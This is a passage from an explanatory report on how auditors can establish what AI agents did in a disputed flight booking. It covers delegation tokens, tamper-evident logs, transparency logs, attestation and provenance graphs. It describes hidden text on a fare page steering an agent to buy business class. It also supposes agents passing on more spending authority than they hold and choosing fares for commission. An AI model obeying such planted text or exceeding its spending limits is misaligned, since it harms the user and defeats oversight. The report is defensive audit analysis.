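| An intent mandate | A cheap flight, refundable | Yes, because the ticket is non-cancellable |
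| A cart mandate | This ticket at this price, with her signature | No |

The last row would decide the dispute against her if she had read what she signed, but the signature only shows that somebody approved the cart with her key. If her agent's screen displayed "Flight to your destination: approve?" and she had to follow a link to see the fare class, she would have a reasonable complaint against the agent's operator, even though the airline did nothing wrong.

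The intent mandate has a related weakness because the agent writes the plain-language description and the user only confirms it. If the agent misunderstood her request, the description could contain the same mistake, and she might approve it in a hurry. An auditor should therefore also ask for her original message. If the message contains "cheap" and the mandate doesn't, the agent left the word out before the agency was involved.

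### Delegation without a token

Agents don't need any of these tokens to delegate work. The user's agent can write to the agency's agent, "Please book a flight for my user", and the agency's agent can order the ticket through the agency's own account. The airline then has a valid token that identifies the agency but not the user, and that has no "act" claim. As far as the airline can tell, the agency is acting for itself, so this is neither delegation nor impersonation in the terms of RFC 8693.

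Delegating by unsigned message is likely to be common, since it takes no preparation. People delegate just as informally when they phone a travel agent, but the travel agent normally knows who is calling, and her agency is responsible for what she books. If the agency's AI agent receives an unsigned message instead and nobody stores it, the delegation leaves no evidence.

A message can also pass on more authority than its sender has. If the user let agent-7 spend up to 250 euros, agent-7 can't pay for a business-class ticket itself, but it can write "any fare is fine" to an agency that has credit with the airline. An authorisation server following the identity-chaining draft would catch this in a token exchange, because it would verify that the requested scope isn't broader than the presented token's. A message between two language models doesn't go through such a check unless a developer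 adds one.

The best evidence of this kind of delegation is the message itself, signed by the sender and stored by both companies. A cautious agency could also require a token or mandate from the user before making any purchase, and include the identifier of that token or mandate in its order to the airline. This would slow down simple bookings, so agencies will probably do it only for expensive bookings, or after they have lost a few disputes.

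### Permissions that change during a task

A user can change her mind while her agents are still working. In the booking, the airline's server issued its token a minute before the expiry time of 10:42:45. Suppose the user cancelled her request a few seconds later and her operator immediately withdrew agent-7's permission. The airline's token would still be valid. According to Jones and colleagues, an exchange doesn't closely link the old token to the new one, and the protocol doesn't generally pass on withdrawals. The airline could sell the ticket in good faith, and its log would show a valid token.

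A valid token shows an auditor that the airline was entitled to accept the order, but not that the user still wanted it. The auditor also needs to know when the user cancelled, when the user's operator told the agency and when the agency placed the order. If the agency received the cancellation before placing the order, it should probably pay. Otherwise, the loss might fall on the user or the operator, depending on their contract.

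Short token lifetimes limit the damage but don't remove the problem. A server may give a transaction token a longer life than the access token it replaces. Schwenkschuster and colleagues advise against letting the airline's server issue refresh tokens, because the agency could use them to get new access tokens and keep buying after the user had logged out or withdrawn her permission.

Permission can also expand, as when the user approves a higher price. This matters more for long-running agents, such as Kühlewind and Birkholz's example of a procurement agent that orders stock for days or weeks while policies change and managers approve exceptions. By the end, the agent's first token may no longer match what it was allowed to do. Their separate records for changes of permission are meant for such cases.

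### The confused deputy

All of these records can be in order even if somebody tricked the agent. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its own rights. The term comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, which describes a compiler that had permission to write in a protected directory to store usage statistics. Customers could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one entered the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler overwrote the file because it used its own permission to write there, which the customer did not have.

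AI agents are well suited to this role because they have broad permissions and take instructions from text. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on adopting agents with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to TechInformed, the guidance describes a confused-deputy scenario. TechInformed also reports the agencies' warnings that one compromise does more harm if the agent has too many privileges, and that opaque agent systems are harder to audit. NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* page adds that the document covers risks from components, integrations and downstream use. For the travel agency, these would include every fare site its agent reads.

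Delegation tokens stop some of these attacks. Suppose another of the agency's customers writes to agent-42, "Cancel booking 7F3K and credit the refund to me", but the booking belongs to our user. If agent-42 uses the agency's own account, the airline sees an authorised agency cancelling one of its bookings, and complies. If agent-42 has to use a token that names the customer it's working for, the airline can see that this customer doesn't own the booking and refuse. The log entry for the refused request would also name the customer who made it.

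The same tokens don't help if the attacker reaches the agent while it's working for the real user. If hidden text on a fare page steered agent-42 to business class, the order would have a valid token and a genuine signature, and the scope would permit the purchase. In the airline's log, it would look like an order from a customer who wanted business class.

A tighter permission would have blocked this order. But if the hidden text had steered agent-42 to an overpriced economy seat for 249 euros, the order would have satisfied the macaroon's limits too. The sign of the attack would be in the text agent-42 read before it chose the fare, which an authorisation server never receives.

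## How can an auditor tell whether records were altered or left out?

If hidden text on a fare page steered agent-42 to business class, the best evidence would be a copy of that page in the agency's log. The agency might want to hide that copy because it would show that its agent was tricked. An auditor therefore has to consider that the agency may have edited the log or never recorded the page. Existing tools can expose most edits if the agency uses them before the dispute starts, but missing records are much harder to detect.

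### Hash chains

The simplest protection against tampering is a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the record before it. If H is the hash function, r(i) is the content of record i, and || joins two pieces of data, then the hash of each record is:

```
h(i) = H( h(i-1) || r(i) )
```

The first record has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed value, such as a row of zeros. Here are three records from the agency's log, with invented four-digit hashes:

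| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:41:33, user's agent asks for a cheap flight, up to 250 euros | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:41:42, airline's agent reports that economy is full | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | 10:41:45, order one business-class seat | b204 | 59fa |

Suppose the agency deletes "up to 250 euros" from record 1. The record's hash changes from 7c1e to, say, e83d. Record 2 still contains 7c1e, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will notice the edit. The agency can put e83d into record 2, but this changes record 2's hash, so record 3 no longer matches it. Once the agency has updated record 3 as well, the chain is valid again and ends in a new hash, such as 1d90.

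Recomputing a hash chain is quick, even for a million records. *halo-record*, an open-source package that records an agent's actions in a hash chain, lets anyone verify a chain without a secret key. This is convenient for customers, but it also means the operator needs no secret to build a replacement chain. Its developer, Brian Kuan, warns in the documentation that an operator can "delete the bad day and re-seal the chain".

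The agency could also delete record 3. Records 1 and 2 would still form a valid chain, ending in b204, and nothing in it would show that an order had followed.

An auditor can detect both tricks if someone outside the agency saved the hash 59fa and the number of records at the time. If the agency later presents a chain whose third hash is 1d90, or one with only two records, it has changed its log. The auditor's software must hash the same bytes as the agency's did, so halo-record writes every record in a standard form that fixes details such as field order.

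### Logs that an intruder can't rewrite

A machine can't always send its latest hash to an outsider. In the late 1990s, cryptographers looked for a way to protect logs on machines that can be trusted until an attacker breaks in. Such a log must prevent an attacker who steals today's key from changing yesterday's records. Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* credits Bellare and Yee with first defining this property. Bellare and Yee later published a full version of the underlying cryptography in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001).

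Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, combined a hash chain with a key that changes after every record. The machine and a trusted server first agree on a secret key A(0). For each record M(i), the machine then does the following:

```
Y(i)   = H( M(i) || Y(i-1) )    extend the hash chain
Z(i)   = MAC( A(i), Y(i) )      compute a code with the current key
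A(i+1) = F( A(i) )              derive the next key, then erase A(i)
```

A MAC (message authentication code) depends on both the data and a secret key. The machine computes each key from the previous one using F, a one-way function, so nobody can recover an earlier key from a later one. An attacker who breaks in after record 1,000 finds only the current key, A(1001). If she edits record 900, she can repair the hash chain, but she can't compute a new MAC for the record because A(900) is no longer on the machine. The server still knows A(0), so it can derive every key and check every MAC.

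Ma and Tsudik found that an attacker can delete the most recent records, which probably show the break-in, and the server won't notice unless it knows how many records to expect. The machine could solve this by writing records at a fixed rate, but that wastes resources because real events come irregularly.

The other gap arises when someone checks the log before the server has received all of it. That person sends the server only the last hash and its code, so an attacker can edit old records, recompute the later hashes and use the stolen key to produce a valid final code. The server would detect the changes later, when it had the whole log and checked each code, but an investigator might already have relied on the false version.

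Ma and Tsudik's solution merges each new code into one running code for the entire log and erases the individual codes. An attacker can't remove the last ten records from the running code, because she would need codes that the machine has already erased.

All of these designs assume that the machine's owner behaves honestly at the start. The booking agency sets up its own log, so it could keep a copy of A(0) and later produce valid codes for any history it liked. Forward-secure logs therefore defend well against an intruder, and possibly against an agent that takes over its machine, but they do little against the operator.

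### Merkle trees

Someone other than the operator has to store hashes from the log, in case the operator is dishonest. A plain hash chain is awkward for this because an auditor checking record 3 against the final hash needs some data from every later record, and an agency might write a million records in a day.

A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The log hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, called the root, remains:

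```
                      root
               /                \
          h(1-4)                 h(5-8)
         /      \               /      \
     h(1-2)    h(3-4)       h(5-6)    h(7-8)
      /  \      /  \         /  \      /  \
     r1  r2    r3  r4       r5  r6    r7  r8
```

Suppose the auditor has record 3 and a root that an outsider saved. The log sends her an *inclusion proof*, here the hash of record 4, h(1-2) and h(5-8). She hashes record 3 and combines the result with the hash of record 4 to get h(3-4). Combining that with h(1-2) gives h(1-4), and combining h(1-4) with h(5-8) gives a root. If this root matches the saved one, record 3 was in the log in exactly this form.

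The proof needs three hashes for eight records and one more each time the log doubles, or about log₂ *n* hashes for *n* records. For a log with a million records, the proof needs 20 hashes, which is 640 bytes with SHA-256's 32-byte hashes. The auditor learns almost nothing about the other customers, because she receives only hashes.

A *consistency proof* shows that a log has only added records since an earlier time. Suppose somebody saved the root, h(1-4), when the log had four records, and the log now has eight. The log's operator sends h(5-8), and the reader combines it with the saved value. If she gets the new root, the first four records haven't changed. If the operator had edited record 2 since then, the new tree would contain a different h(1-4), and the operator would have no practical way to find an h(5-8) that hid the difference. For other sizes the proof needs more hashes, but their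 number also grows with the logarithm of the log's size.

A transparency log is an append-only log that offers both kinds of proof. Its operator regularly signs the current root together with the number of records. Anyone who keeps a signed root for eight records can prove that the log once had eight, so the operator can't remove the latest records without risking detection.

### Two readers, two histories

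The log's operator could keep two trees, one where the user's request includes a limit of 250 euros and one where it has no limit. The operator gives the user a signed root from the first tree and the auditor a signed root from the second. Every proof is valid within its own tree, so neither the user nor the auditor can detect the fraud alone.

If the two readers compare their roots, they have strong evidence that the log is dishonest, because the operator signed both roots and an honest log never has two different roots for the same number of records. But a user and an auditor who have never met probably won't compare roots unless someone arranges it.

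Witnesses check a log's consistency for auditors. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it saw from a log. When the log publishes a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and countersigns only if the proof is valid. A witness that has countersigned a root from one tree would therefore refuse a root from a conflicting tree. The witness doesn't need to read any records, so the check takes little computation and reveals little about their contents.

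The operator might try to show each tree to different witnesses. If the auditor accepts a root only when three of five named witnesses have countersigned it, the operator would need at least one witness to sign the roots of both trees, because any two groups of three share at least one member. If she requires four countersignatures, any two groups share at least three members, so the operator would need three dishonest witnesses. However, the operator then can't get a new root accepted while two witnesses are offline.

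Witnesses also can't protect a record until they have seen a root that includes it. If the agency sends out a root at the top of every hour, it can rewrite the 10:42 order until 11:00. If the user complained at 10:50, the agency would still have time to alter the order. For purchases, the agency should probably register each order immediately instead of waiting for the next batch. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a public blockchain in place of named witnesses, but there is still a delay between roots.

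### Certificate Transparency and SCITT

Websites already depend on transparency logs. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate from one of many certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' keys. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued false certificates for Google's sites and others. Google had no list of the certificates DigiNotar issued, so it couldn't look for false ones.

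Google's engineers designed Certificate Transparency, in which certificate authorities submit their certificates to public logs. Website owners can search these logs for certificates they never requested. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject publicly issued certificates that lack evidence of logging. That evidence is usually a signed promise from the log's operator to add the certificate within a set time, commonly 24 hours, and others have to check that the operator does so.

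Certificate Transparency works largely because browsers reject certificates that haven't been logged. Agents have no equivalent enforcement, although an airline could create it by refusing any order without a receipt from a log. Bookings, unlike certificates, are private, and people may have a legal right to get personal data erased, so an agency would normally log only a hash of each order. A user can't search a list of hashes for bookings that somebody made in her name without her knowledge.

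The IETF's general version of this idea is SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes it for supply chains, but SCITT statements can be about almost anything. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its registration policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt. Anyone with the statement and the receipt can check that the service registered it.

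If the agency registered the hash of its order at 10:41:46, it could not later replace the order with one for an economy seat. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that operators register all consequential records before these leave the operator's environment, "or as soon as network conditions permit". The exception is reasonable for a device on a bad connection, but a dishonest agency could use it to delay registration. They also suggest registering records with several transparency services, in case someone takes over one of them.

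SCITT became a Proposed Standard, the entry level of the IETF's standards track, in June 2026 as RFC 9943. Articles and drafts from later in the summer still call it a draft, including the September document by Kühlewind and Birkholz, who himself co-wrote the standard. A companion document on how programs talk to a transparency service was awaiting publication, according to the working group's list of documents, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*.

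No standard yet specifies what an agent should put in such a statement. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), an Internet-Draft from August, lists at least seven other drafts for signed or chained records of agents' actions. If the agency and the airline chose different formats, their receipts would both be valid, but an auditor would need software for each format.

### Remote attestation

A transparency log doesn't check whether a record is true, so the agency can still have a clerk write "no price limit received" and register the statement within a second. Remote attestation makes this harder by providing hardware-backed evidence of which program produced a record.

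Suppose the agency runs a recorder, a small program with public source code, inside a protected part of a server's processor. The recorder keeps its signing key there, where the agency can't read it. IETF's *RFC 9334* (2023) calls its framework for such checks RATS (Remote Attestation Procedures), and gives each party a role:

1. The agency's server is the *attester*. A trusted component of its hardware hashes the recorder at launch and signs the result. The signed measurements are the *evidence*.
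2. The chip maker is the *endorser*. It vouches that the signing component belongs to a genuine chip.
3. The recorder's developer is the *reference value provider*. It publishes the hash that an unmodified recorder should have.
4. A *verifier* checks the evidence against the endorsement and the reference value, then issues an *attestation result*.
5. The airline or the auditor is the *relying party*, which uses the result to decide whether to trust the records.

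If the evidence also covers the recorder's public key, a valid signature on a record shows that this recorder wrote it. A clerk at the agency could no longer sign a record manually, and a modified recorder would have a different hash. This partly fixes the problem of operators signing whatever they like with their own keys. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat attestation and transparency as separate protections that an operator can combine. Attestation shows whether a record is authentic, and a transparency log shows whether it existed at the time the operator claims.

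Most systems measure a program when it starts. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* notes that continuous attestation at runtime "remains largely undefined", and offers a specification for public review. This is a serious gap for agents, because an agent could load a new prompt from a database an hour after launch, and the measurement would stay the same unless the software was designed to measure prompts too.

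#### TRACE

On 25 August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would host TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), a specification for attested records of agents. OPAQUE, which sells software for protected computing, developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, then contributed it to the foundation. TRACE mostly combines existing standards, including SPIFFE for the agent's identity, RATS for attestation and SCITT for registration in a log.

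The documentation of *TRACE v0.1* has a sample record for a payment agent. These are some of its fields:

| Field | Content of the sample | What an auditor still can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | An AMD platform and a hash of the software | Whether the software's inputs were true |
| Policy | A hash of the rules, with the mode "enforce" | Whether the rules were sensible |
| Tool transcript | A hash of the transcript and a count of three calls | What the calls were, unless somebody kept the transcript |
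| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a hash of its weights | Whether the model provider really ran that model |

Anthropic doesn't release the weights of its Claude models (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), so a customer's server can't hash them. The operator would have to copy the hash from a statement by Anthropic, and the attestation would show only that the operator's software put this value in the record. To give an auditor real evidence of which hosted model answered, the provider would have to attest its own servers, and even that wouldn't show whether the answer was sensible.

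Infosecurity Magazine (2026) quotes OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, as saying that general adoption of TRACE would let people prove what agents "actually did". This is roughly right for tool calls that pass through the attested software. But if the agency's agent also had an ordinary web browser, it could buy a ticket there without adding to the count of three. The evidence also depends on the chip's keys staying secret. Side-channel attacks can sometimes extract secrets from a chip's physical behaviour, such as its timing or power use, and an operator with its own servers has plenty of opportunity to try one.

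TRACE's June documentation describes it as a developer preview and warns of incompatible changes before version 1.0. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems can download a package many times, so this figure is a poor measure of how many operators use it. The announcement also named the Coalition for Secure AI as the host of the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed mentions of the coalition from their statements.

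### Events that nobody recorded

Hashes, proofs and attestations cover only events that were recorded. If the agency's agent read the fare page with the hidden text but its recorder skipped the page, the remaining records would still form an unbroken chain. A transparency log would register that chain, and every witness would countersign.

The halo-record documentation distinguishes integrity from completeness, because an operator can fail to write a record without breaking the chain. Kuan's remedy is a witness outside the operator's control that periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. A witness run by the operator proves nothing to a customer, as Help Net Security's *Halo-record* notes.

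The package also has a command that compares a chain with its witness and returns what the documentation calls a "completeness verdict". That term is too strong. The comparison can show that the agency deleted a record after the witness counted it, but if a record was never created, the count will still match and the verdict will be favourable. Bindschaedler and colleagues are more careful and list completeness as something their system doesn't try to provide.

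Operators can guard against some omissions. A recorder can write a "still running" entry every minute, so that an outage leaves a visible gap. A gateway can refuse to forward a request until it has a receipt showing that the request was recorded, so an agent would have to find another route to act unrecorded. Neither measure helps if the operator wants to leave records out, since the operator can keep writing "still running" entries while recording is off or give the agent a route around the gateway.

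### Records that both sides sign

An omission is easier to expose if another company has a record of the same event. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system built on this principle for networks whose members don't trust each other. Each member keeps a hash chain of the messages it sends and receives, and no member can exchange a message without committing to its log.

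Here is how the agency would send its order for the ticket:

1. The agency adds "sent this order to the airline" to its log. It then sends the order together with the previous hash in its log, the new entry's sequence number and a signature over that number and the new hash.
2. The airline recomputes the new hash from this data and checks the signature. If either is wrong, it discards the order.
3. The airline adds "received this order from the agency" to its own log, along with the agency's signed commitment.
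4. The airline returns an acknowledgement with the same kind of data about its own log.

Each company now has proof of what the other logged. If the agency later produces a log without the order, that log won't match the hash the agency signed, and the airline can show this to anyone. The agency can't invent a message from the airline, because a "received" entry requires the sender's signature. If a company keeps two versions of its log, it can't produce one continuous chain that matches all the hashes it has signed.

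In the refund dispute, two-sided records would settle whether the airline's agent said that economy was full. The statement could still be false. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Two-sided records also don't help with the fare page, because an ordinary website doesn't sign its pages or log who read them. And if the agency and the airline agreed to hide a message about commissions, both could leave it out of their records.

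### Replaying a log

PeerReview also checks whether each member behaved correctly. Every member has a set of witnesses that regularly fetch the member's log, start a reference copy of its software from a saved state and feed the copy the recorded inputs. If the copy's outputs differ from those in the log, the member broke the rules, and the witnesses have evidence that anybody can check.

The researchers tested this on a network file system, an email system and a system for distributing data to many computers. The strict version was practical only for up to hundreds of members, because the number of messages grew with the square of the membership. By accepting a small chance of missing a fault, they could scale it to much larger networks. For each member, either the member or at least one of its witnesses has to be honest.

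Replaying requires deterministic software, which always gives the same outputs for the same inputs. A language model normally isn't deterministic in use, because it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and the surrounding software picks one at random. If the witnesses gave agent-42's prompt to the same model again, it might choose the economy seat, and this difference would prove nothing about the agency. Even with the random choice switched off, small rounding differences between runs can change an answer.

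The agency could record the model's answer as an input, like a message from outside. The witnesses could then check everything around the model, for example whether the agency's software carried out the tool call in the answer. They would have to accept the answer itself as recorded, so a dishonest agency could write its own answer and blame the model. If the agency rents its model from another company, that company could prevent this by signing each answer.

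Replaying also can't detect bad judgment. Haeberlen and colleagues distinguish the letter of a protocol from its spirit, and a witness can check only the letter. If the agency's software lets the model choose any fare, buying the most expensive seat follows the rules. The witnesses would also have to read the agency's prompts and customer messages, which the agency has good reason to keep private.

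### The last receipt

Two-sided records depend on one party sending the last message, which it can withhold. When the agency sends a signed order, the airline has its proof, but the agency has none until the airline acknowledges the order. The airline could keep the order and stay silent. If the agency also had to acknowledge the acknowledgement, it would send the last message and could withhold that one. Adding more receipts only changes who goes last. Cryptographers call this the fair exchange problem, and two parties can't fully solve it without a third.

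In PeerReview, the witnesses are the third party. If the airline doesn't acknowledge the order, the agency gives it to the airline's witnesses, who forward it. If the airline still doesn't respond, the witnesses mark the airline as suspected, and honest members can refuse to deal with it until it answers. The witnesses can't call it guilty, because a broken connection looks the same as a refusal. An auditor who finds months later that a receipt is missing can't tell which happened either.

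A company can also refuse its counterparty's next request until the counterparty sends the missing receipt. Suppose the airline had truthfully answered that economy seats were available for 180 euros, but the agency wanted to sell business class. The agency could leave the answer unacknowledged and later claim that it never arrived. But if the airline accepts only orders that include the hash of its latest answer, the agency can't buy the ticket without acknowledging that answer. This works only while the other side still wants something, so the last message in a transaction remains the easiest to deny receiving.

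## Can the records show why an agent did what it did?

Suppose the auditor has complete, signed and witnessed logs from all three companies. They show that agent-42 received the user's request for a cheap flight, read a fare page with hidden text recommending business class, got the airline's false report that economy was full, and then ordered a business-class seat. The hidden text, the false report, or the two together could have caused the order. Agent-42 might also have chosen business class without either, because its instructions favoured fares with a high commission. The logs show what happened before the order, but not what caused it.

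Provenance standards go further than ordinary logs, because they record which inputs, steps and parties contributed to a result.

### The booking as a provenance graph

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines a general vocabulary for provenance with three basic types. An *entity* is a thing, such as a message or a file. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. People and companies can therefore be agents in PROV, so the user, the agency and agent-42 all qualify.

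In PROV's notation, the last part of the booking might look like this:

```
entity(request)     entity(fare_page)     entity(seat_report)
entity(order)       entity(ticket)
activity(choose_fare)     activity(sell_ticket)
agent(agent42)      agent(agency)         agent(airline_agent)

used(choose_fare, request)
used(choose_fare, fare_page)
used(choose_fare, seat_report)
wasGeneratedBy(order, choose_fare)
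wasAssociatedWith(choose_fare, agent42)
actedOnBehalfOf(agent42, agency)

used(sell_ticket, order)
wasGeneratedBy(ticket, sell_ticket)
wasAssociatedWith(sell_ticket, airline_agent)
wasDerivedFrom(ticket, order)
```

The relations point backwards in time, so an auditor can start at the ticket and follow them to the sale, the order, the choice of fare and finally the three inputs. The spans of a trace would show only which operation called which, unless somebody had added the data as attributes.

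"wasAssociatedWith" assigns an agent responsibility for an activity, and can also name a plan the agent meant to follow. If the agency recorded agent-42's instructions as the plan, the auditor could see whether they mentioned commissions. "actedOnBehalfOf" records delegation. Under W3C's definition, the party that delegates keeps some responsibility for the outcome, but the definition doesn't specify how much, so the auditor couldn't use it to determine who pays for the ticket.

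The graph is missing the most important line for the dispute, `wasDerivedFrom(order, fare_page)`, which would mean that the page affected the order in some way. W3C warns that using something isn't enough to show derivation, and gives the example of a painter who mixes a paint but never puts it on the canvas. Under the standard, whoever writes the record decides whether a derivation took place. The agency can therefore record that agent-42 used the page, leave out the derivation, and comply fully with PROV.

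PROV is better at handling disagreement between the companies. A set of provenance statements can form a *bundle*, which is itself an entity with its own provenance. The agency's account and the airline's account can be separate bundles, each attributed to the company that wrote it. If they contradict each other, the auditor can keep both and still know who claimed what.

### Prompts and model calls

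The activity "choose_fare" doesn't show the part that is specific to AI agents. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover it, using terms from MCP and splitting an agent's decision into smaller pieces. A tool execution is an activity of the agent and may depend on one or more model invocations, which are also activities. Each invocation uses a prompt and a specific model, which is recorded with settings such as its temperature (how much randomness goes into its answers). The invocation produces a response, which the graph attributes to the agent.

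In the flight example, the prompt would be a separate entity. The auditor could then see whether the hidden text reached the model or the software cut it from the downloaded page before writing the prompt. If the text never reached the model that chose the fare, it probably didn't affect the choice.

PROV-AGENT can hold several AI agents in one graph, and one agent's output can be another's input. But Souza and colleagues don't describe a separate type for messages between agents, so the airline's report about economy seats would be recorded as ordinary data. Developers could link it to the agent that produced it, but they would have to agree on how to represent replies, refusals and delegated tasks.

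PROV-AGENT is built into Flowcept, an open-source system for recording scientific computations. A developer adds one line above a tool's code, and Flowcept records the tool's inputs and outputs. A wrapper around the language model records prompts and responses. As with tracing, calls without the added code are not recorded. The only details the first version recorded about an agent were its name and identifier, although the design allows for more, such as the version of its tools.

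Souza and colleagues tested the system on a workflow that imitated one under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for a metal 3D printer that builds parts layer by layer. Sensors collect data on each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several possible settings, and an AI agent using GPT-4o picks one of those settings for the next layer. Each decision becomes an input to the next, so a mistake could spread through a print with thousands of layers.

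The researchers demonstrated five queries. One traced a decision back to the first sensor data, another retrieved the prompt and response behind a surprising decision, and another followed a faulty decision forward to everything it might have affected. These are the right queries for an audit, but the researchers call the evaluation preliminary, and they did not report how often the answers were correct or how much the recording slowed the system. The live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation didn't exist yet. The workflow belonged to one laboratory, so the test involved no competing companies with reasons to hide records.

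### What influenced the order, and what justified it?

A graph with all the prompts would still mix connections that software observed with connections that somebody guessed. Wang and colleagues, whose survey separates what influenced an outcome from what supports it, also sort the connections by how anyone could come to know them. Applied to the booking, their main categories look like this:

| Connection | Example | How an auditor can establish it |
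|---|---|---|
| Use and generation | Agent-42's prompt contained the fare page, and an order came out | The agent's software can log it directly |
| Dependence | Without the hidden text, the order would have been different | By rerunning the decision with the text removed, or by tracking how data moved through the program |
| Support | The seat report justified buying business class | By reading both and making a judgment |
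| Contradiction | The seat report conflicts with the airline's seat inventory | By comparing the two |

More detailed logging improves only the first row. An agency could record every word fragment its model produced and still not know whether the order depended on the hidden text. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend logging each step of an agent's work and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun decisions and on people who judge the evidence by fixed rules. This seems right, though it would put copycat vendors at a disadvantage, since monitoring products usually offer detailed logs.

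Even if the seat report had been true, it could have fully explained the order without supporting it. A full economy cabin would not justify a business-class ticket for someone who had asked for a cheap flight with a limit of 250 euros. Agent-42 should have gone back and asked her.

An agent's memory makes its inputs harder to trace. Many agents save notes between tasks, and agent-42 might have a note from March that "this customer prefers comfort". The note could come from something the customer wrote, from the model's guess about her, or from hidden text on another website. The memory systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed commonly saved and retrieved notes, but none fully handled conflicts between notes or checked the evidence behind them. An auditor might find the note in September's prompt and be unable to learn where it came from.

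Wang and colleagues chose their 71 works by starting from 15 well-known ones and following citations in both directions. Fifty-one had passed peer review, 17 were preprints and 3 were standards or specifications. The researchers screened the works jointly, without a second person coding them independently. They warn that a work may be missing only because the citations they followed didn't lead to it.

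They report three gaps:

- Few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses, such as checking claims, blocking unsafe actions and auditing.
- None of the 25 entries in their catalogue of benchmarks tests the whole chain from evidence and tool calls through memory to the final action and any repair.
- The descriptions of the systems they compared do not establish that traces are tamper-evident or attested.

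The third gap exists in these systems, but the search method may make it look larger than it is across the field. None of the 15 starting works is about tamper-evident logging, so the search was more likely to find research on agents than research on hash chains and transparency logs. Wang and colleagues point out that even combining the two kinds of research would not correct a wrong guess about what supported a decision.

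### Provenance of programs and files

People already use provenance records for software and media, but to answer narrower questions. In-toto is an open-source framework for recording how software was made. Whoever carries out a step, such as testing or packaging, signs a statement listing the hashes of the input and output files. If a file's hash at the end of one step differs from its hash at the start of the next, somebody changed the file in between.

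SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades the evidence about how a program was built from its source code. The first level requires that this evidence exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and keep its signing key away from the code it is building.

In a dispute with the supplier of its agent software, the agency could use these standards to show that agent-42's program came from the supplier's source code and that nobody had swapped a component. If the agency also had evidence that this program was running on the day, the supplier would find it hard to blame a local modification.

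C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, does something similar for images, video, audio and documents. A signed manifest contains a hash of the content and can list the tool that produced the content, its source files and later edits. If the airline's agent sent its fares as a document with a manifest, the user could check who had signed it and whether anyone had changed it since. Anyone can remove a manifest, though, so its absence proves little.

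In-toto, SLSA and C2PA all describe files, not conversations between agents. Agent-42's program has the same hash before and after it reads the hidden text, and the messages the auditor needs are written long after the program is built. An operator could use any of these tools to sign a saved transcript, but the transcript would still be a one-sided record.

### Finding the agents from the final text

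Sometimes the auditor has no logs, only the final text, such as a travel plan that several agents wrote together and someone pasted into an email without the agents' names. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to recover which agent wrote which part. The method, called implicit execution tracing, is a form of watermarking.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and scores every possible next token. The method changes these scores slightly, in a pattern that depends on the agent's secret key. It also reshuffles the vocabulary at each step, based on the preceding text, so the agent doesn't favour the same words everywhere. The changes are too small to notice in one sentence, but they accumulate over longer text.

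An auditor with the keys can then test the text against each agent *a*. Slightly simplified, the calculation is:

```
x(j, a) = pattern_a[ shuffle_a( token j ) ]
f(t, a) = average of x(j, a) over 64 tokens, starting at token t
```

The first line looks up how strongly agent *a*'s key favoured the token at position *j*. These values average about zero with the wrong key and higher with the right one. The auditor moves the 64-token window through the text, looks for places where the highest-scoring agent changes, and assigns each stretch between them to the agent with the highest score.

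The tests used groups of four to six agents in three arrangements, all running the small model Llama-3.1-8B. The method assigned between 82% and 87% of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, which had only the text and no keys, got at most about 32% right. Two older watermarking methods, adapted for the test by giving each agent a separate key, are a fairer comparison. They reached 74% to 84%, and the new method beat the better of the two by 2 to 7 percentage points in each setting, so most of the benefit comes from having keys at all.

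The watermark caused no significant loss of accuracy on two sets of 100 maths problems, although a test of that size could easily miss a small loss. It also survived some editing. When the researchers translated the text into Chinese and back, the method's accuracy fell by 5 to 6 points, even though they gave it the true boundaries between agents in this test.

The method depends on a registry that lists each agent's key and the way its model splits text into tokens. Somebody has to run the registry, and all the operators have to register their agents and apply the watermark honestly. Results barely changed when the researchers added enough unused keys to more than triple the number of candidates. But the method, as described, picks the best match among registered agents, so it could attribute an unregistered agent's text to a registered one.

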